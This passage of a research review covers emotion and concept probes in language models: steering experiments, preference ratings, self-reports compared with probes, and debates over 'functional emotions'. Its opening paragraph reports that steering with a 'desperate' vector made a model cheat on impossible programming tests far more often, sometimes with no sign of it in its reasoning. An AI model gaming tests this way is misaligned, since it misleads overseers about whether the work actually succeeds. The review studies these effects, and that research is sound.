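Steering with a concept can also change behaviour without the concept showing in the text. On programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, increasing the steering strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the share of runs in which the model cheated from about 5% to about 70%. In one transcript, with steering at 0.05, the model cheated but its reasoning showed no desperation. A score could therefore detect something relevant to behaviour that a reader of the transcript would miss.

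### The preference experiment

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether scores from unsteered text predict what the model chooses. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between the activities in every pair, presenting each pair in both orders, which made 4,032 questions. They computed Elo ratings from the choices, using a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Being trusted with something important had a rating of 2,465, formatting data into tables had 1,374, and helping with the fraud had 583.

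Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion scores on the words that described it. The "blissful" score correlated with the Elo rating at 0.71, and the "hostile" score at −0.74. These correlations alone don't show that the scores affect the model's choice. For example, a description of fraud contains hostile content, but the model might reject fraud for unrelated reasons.

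They therefore steered half of the activities by adding an emotion vector only at the words for those activities, and repeated the choices. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that previously won half its contests against an unsteered one would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

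Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the original correlation between score and preference. Emotions whose scores better predicted the model's choices also tended to change those choices more when steered. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions when it chooses. It is less clear that each emotion has its own effect, because a general difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions could produce much of the 0.85 correlation.

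The experiment doesn't calibrate the scores. The added vectors were half as long as an average activation, ten times the strength that had such a large effect on blackmail. Adding vectors that long can move a score far outside its range on natural text. Also, an extra 212 Elo points measures how much more often the model chose an activity, not how much bliss was present.

### Asking a model to rate itself

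If a score is supposed to describe the model's own state, one possible check is to ask the model to rate that state. Martorell and Bianchi tried this with eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. After every response, they asked the model to rate its wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9, each in a separate question. They left these questions and answers out of the conversation so they couldn't affect later turns.

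Each rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If a model gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, its rating was 7.4. This captures changes that are too small to alter the digit the model would print.

The probes first had to pass two checks that didn't involve ratings. One was the test with opposed instructions, such as to answer in the happiest or least happy way possible. In the other, a judge model saw two responses to the same message, steered in opposite directions, and picked the one that better expressed a concept such as happiness. The judge was right 63 to 97% of the time, depending on the model and concept, and above chance in all 32 combinations.

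Over the ten turns, however, the average rating rose for all four concepts, by 0.30 to 0.86 points, while the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell. Martorell and Bianchi then measured how closely the ratings and probe scores were related at a given turn. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating rose for each standard deviation increase in the probe score, with the range across the four concepts.

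| Where they took the probe score | Rise in rating |
|---|---|
| Average over the response before the rating question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Start of the next ordinary reply, with no question asked | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Start of the answer to a question about response length | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |

The link between the probe score and the model's ratings was positive and significant in 13 of the 32 combinations before the question and in 19 after it. In those combinations, the probe score explained on average 2.0% of the variance in ratings before the question and 13.6% after it, equivalent to correlations of about 0.14 and 0.37. Both averages leave out the combinations without a significant positive link, so they overstate the overall agreement.

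The rating question moved the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. The question about length moved them as far, so the cause can't be that the rating question asked about feelings. Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct the scores, because the rating question also changed which turns scored high. The median correlation between the scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies was 0.50, but between the scores at the start of the rating answer and at the start of the next ordinary reply it was only 0.12. Part of the disruption may come from the rating answer being a single digit, since scores just before a reply tend to reflect that reply.

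### Are the ratings or the probes at fault?

Low agreement between two instruments doesn't show which one is wrong. In this case there is more evidence against the ratings.

A rating of happiness should follow the happiness probe more closely than the probes for the other three concepts. It did so in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. In Llama 8B, a one-standard-deviation rise in the interest probe went with a rise of 0.77 in the wellbeing rating, compared with 0.10 for the wellbeing probe. On average, the ratings were still more specific to their own probes than they were after Martorell and Bianchi shuffled the probes among the concepts. Similarity between the probes explained little of the confusion. The models also gave similar ratings when asked how the user seemed, so the ratings may partly reflect the general mood of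 the conversation.

The ratings are somewhat connected to these directions. Steering along a concept's probe changed the model's rating of that concept as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points between the negative and positive doses. As a control, Martorell and Bianchi steered two small Llama models along 20 random directions. The probe had a larger effect than every random direction in four of eight cases, so in the other four some random direction changed the rating at least as much.

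The probes have weaknesses too. For impulsivity in two of the models, stronger steering didn't make the judge more accurate, so that check doesn't support treating a larger amount as more impulsive. Martorell and Bianchi also accept that the probes might measure the emotion a response expresses instead of an internal state independent of the conversation. They argue that the ratings would still be a poor measure, because they don't follow even the tone of the model's last response. The study doesn't show whether the probes or the ratings measure any further state that might lie behind that tone.

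The higher agreement after the question only weakly supports the probes. The same computation produces the activation and the rating, so the probe may partly be detecting the number the model is about to give. A model's self-ratings therefore can't replace human ratings of the text for calibration. The study didn't test other wordings or let the models reason before answering, either of which might improve their ratings. Within each family, larger models' ratings didn't match the right probe more often, but the largest model had only 27 billion parameters.

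Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty by creating the state themselves. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added a pain direction to the activations of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and asked whether they noticed anything. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose, the models never named pain. In the remaining one, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 when it was given only the text. Models trained to report injected emotions named them every time, even when the question was worded differently. The information was therefore available to the models, but they didn't report it without training. This is compatible with the shifts in Martorell and Bianchi's ratings, because an average over ten digits can move well before the model's most likely answer changes.

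### The model's answer is a projection too

When the task is to judge a text, a model's own answer is a more serious competitor. A model that has to answer "yes" or "no" in one word in effect computes a margin:

m = u · h

Here h is the rescaled activation after the last layer, and u is the vector the model uses to score the word "yes" minus the one it uses to score "no". The model answers "yes" if m, the projection of h onto u, is above 0. A probe can therefore be more accurate than the model's answer by using a better direction or just a better cutoff.

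In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) separated these two advantages. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical conclusions, half of which followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on kinds of argument that weren't in the probe's training data.

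The model's own margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, so its low accuracy does not show that it knew the answers and hid them. The margins were mostly higher for valid conclusions, but all of them were above the cutoff of 0, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations. Moving the cutoff to a value fitted on other kinds of argument raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, because it brought the margins back to around 0. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only slightly higher than the margin's (0.989 compared with 0.980).

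### Why the ESG probes beat the models' answers

Hazenoot and colleagues also compared their probes with the models' own answers about environmental, social and governance content. They gave each model a definition of the topic, asked for a yes-or-no answer, and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. The probes scored higher in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 6.1 percentage points in accuracy and 0.046 in AUROC. The difference was statistically significant in nine comparisons for accuracy and eight for AUROC.

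Some of the probes' lead in accuracy probably comes from the cutoff. On environmental sentences, Llama's own answers had a slightly higher AUROC than its first concept vector (0.969 against 0.962) but a lower accuracy (86.4% against 89.4%). The researchers fitted the vector's cutoff to labelled sentences, while the model's answers used the default. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, though, so the probes must also have ranked the sentences better.

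The labels may explain much of that. The table compares the AUROC of the four models' answers and probes with that of a classifier using only word and word-pair counts.

| Topic | Models' own answers | Word counts | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.969 to 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| Social | 0.860 to 0.937 | 0.943 | 0.972 to 0.976 |
| Governance | 0.830 to 0.861 | 0.894 | 0.909 to 0.913 |

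The comparison is rough, because the first column comes from 500 test sentences and the other two from cross-validation over all 2,000. Even so, the word counts beat every model's own answer on social and governance sentences without using any activations. The word counts and the probes both used labelled examples, which show what the experts counted as governance, while the models had only a definition. With only 100 labels, the probe matched the accuracy of the model's own answer in eight of the twelve cases, and with 250 it did so in eleven. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information missing from the response. That may be true, but a probe could also beat the model's own answer by learning the experts' rule from the labels.

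### Do hidden states know more than the model says?

Studies disagree about how much activations help in judging whether an answer is correct, partly because they use different baselines. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a large advantage. They computed the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers to fifty questions, then used it to choose answers in multiple-choice tests. This was more accurate than using the model's own probabilities, by up to 32 percentage points on tests of factual knowledge and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, which includes tempting false answers.

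Part of this lead may come from how the baseline scored the model's answers. It used the probability of each option's text following the question, which can depend on the answer's length and how common its words are, as well as on whether the answer is true. Listing the options as A, B, C and D and comparing the probabilities of the letters would avoid this problem and might be a stronger baseline.

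Comparisons with other baselines have found much smaller gains, or none. When Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the model's output raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for another, but by less than 0.005 on a task where the output information was already nearly perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, which was within the noise. The paper explains that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not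 represent. But the model itself decides whether to refuse a question or invent an answer, so its activations must encode that decision.

These small gains are compatible with the ESG study because the tasks differ. Whether a sentence is about governance depends on the sentence, which is in the model's input, and on the experts' criteria, which a probe can learn from labels. On tasks that test factual knowledge, a probe can't learn from labels a fact that the model never learned. Most of what a probe can find on those tasks may already be in the model's output, provided that researchers read the output well.

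Estimates of quantities are a partial exception. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model fitted to hidden states with a few dozen labels often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text did, especially for less common statistics. A linear model trained only on other variables could also be more accurate than the text, so the advantage can't be entirely due to training on labels for the statistic being estimated.

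A fair test of a worry readout would compare the probe with the model's own ratings, after giving the model the same help that the probe gets: a definition, labelled examples in the prompt and a cutoff fitted to labels. If the probe still ranked messages better, it would be the better instrument, whether or not the model had information that its ratings left out.

### Does the score describe the text or the model?

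A high score for "afraid" could mean that the model represents a customer, a character in a story, or the assistant itself as afraid. In each case, the activation is a state of the model in the sense that the model computed it.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that represents only the assistant's emotions. They generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant had different, randomly assigned emotions, and computed separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The vectors for the assistant's emotion while the assistant spoke were very similar to those for the human's emotion while the human spoke. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" changed the results little. The model therefore seems to distinguish the current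 speaker's emotion from the other speaker's, but they found no separate representation for the assistant's emotions.

The score can also switch from one person's emotion to another's within a single text. In 16 prompts, two people felt different emotions, and the next sentence mentioned both people again. In later layers, the score for each person's emotion rose when the text returned to that person, although nobody's feelings had changed.

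The emotion directions thus track whichever emotion is relevant to the current words, so a "calm" score at one point in a conversation doesn't measure how calm the assistant has been throughout. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that would show a speaker's emotion at every token, but didn't find one. They suggest that an assistant's tone may stay consistent because the model activates similar concepts afresh at each token, perhaps by retrieving them from earlier text through attention. They don't rule out a lasting state that their probes missed.

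### Objections to "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that these representations drive patterns of behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even the functional claim is too strong. In their account, the two functions of emotions are to interpret a situation and to reorganise how a person processes it.

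They accept that Claude does something like the first, since its scores respond flexibly to context. But they object to treating a consistent direction for each emotion as evidence of a distinct emotional state. Brain-imaging research has not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion, and the same emotion varies between people and occasions. To them, a single, stable fear vector looks more like the learned meaning of "fear" than a distinct emotional state.

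However, the vector is uniform partly because of the method. Averaging activations across 1,200 stories gives one vector for fear no matter how much the stories differ, so getting a single vector doesn't show that the model represents fear the same way each time. This weakens the contrast with human brains, but it doesn't make the vector better evidence of an emotion.

Their second objection is that fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and that these changes are part of the emotion itself. They argue that Claude's representations change what it writes just as any other context would, while the computation behind each token keeps the same structure. That structure is fixed, but what the model attends to depends on its activations and can differ from one text to the next. Researchers could therefore measure whether the "afraid" vector narrows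 attention. The steering experiments didn't test this, since they measured the model's outputs.

Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body or conscious feeling. They would be persuaded by sustained changes across several parts of the system, such as attention, processing speed and the kinds of response it gives. Sofroniew and colleagues question whether persistence is the right test for a model that can look up earlier text when needed. An experiment could address both positions by adding the "afraid" vector during one passage, then checking whether the model attends more to threatening words in later passages without the vector.
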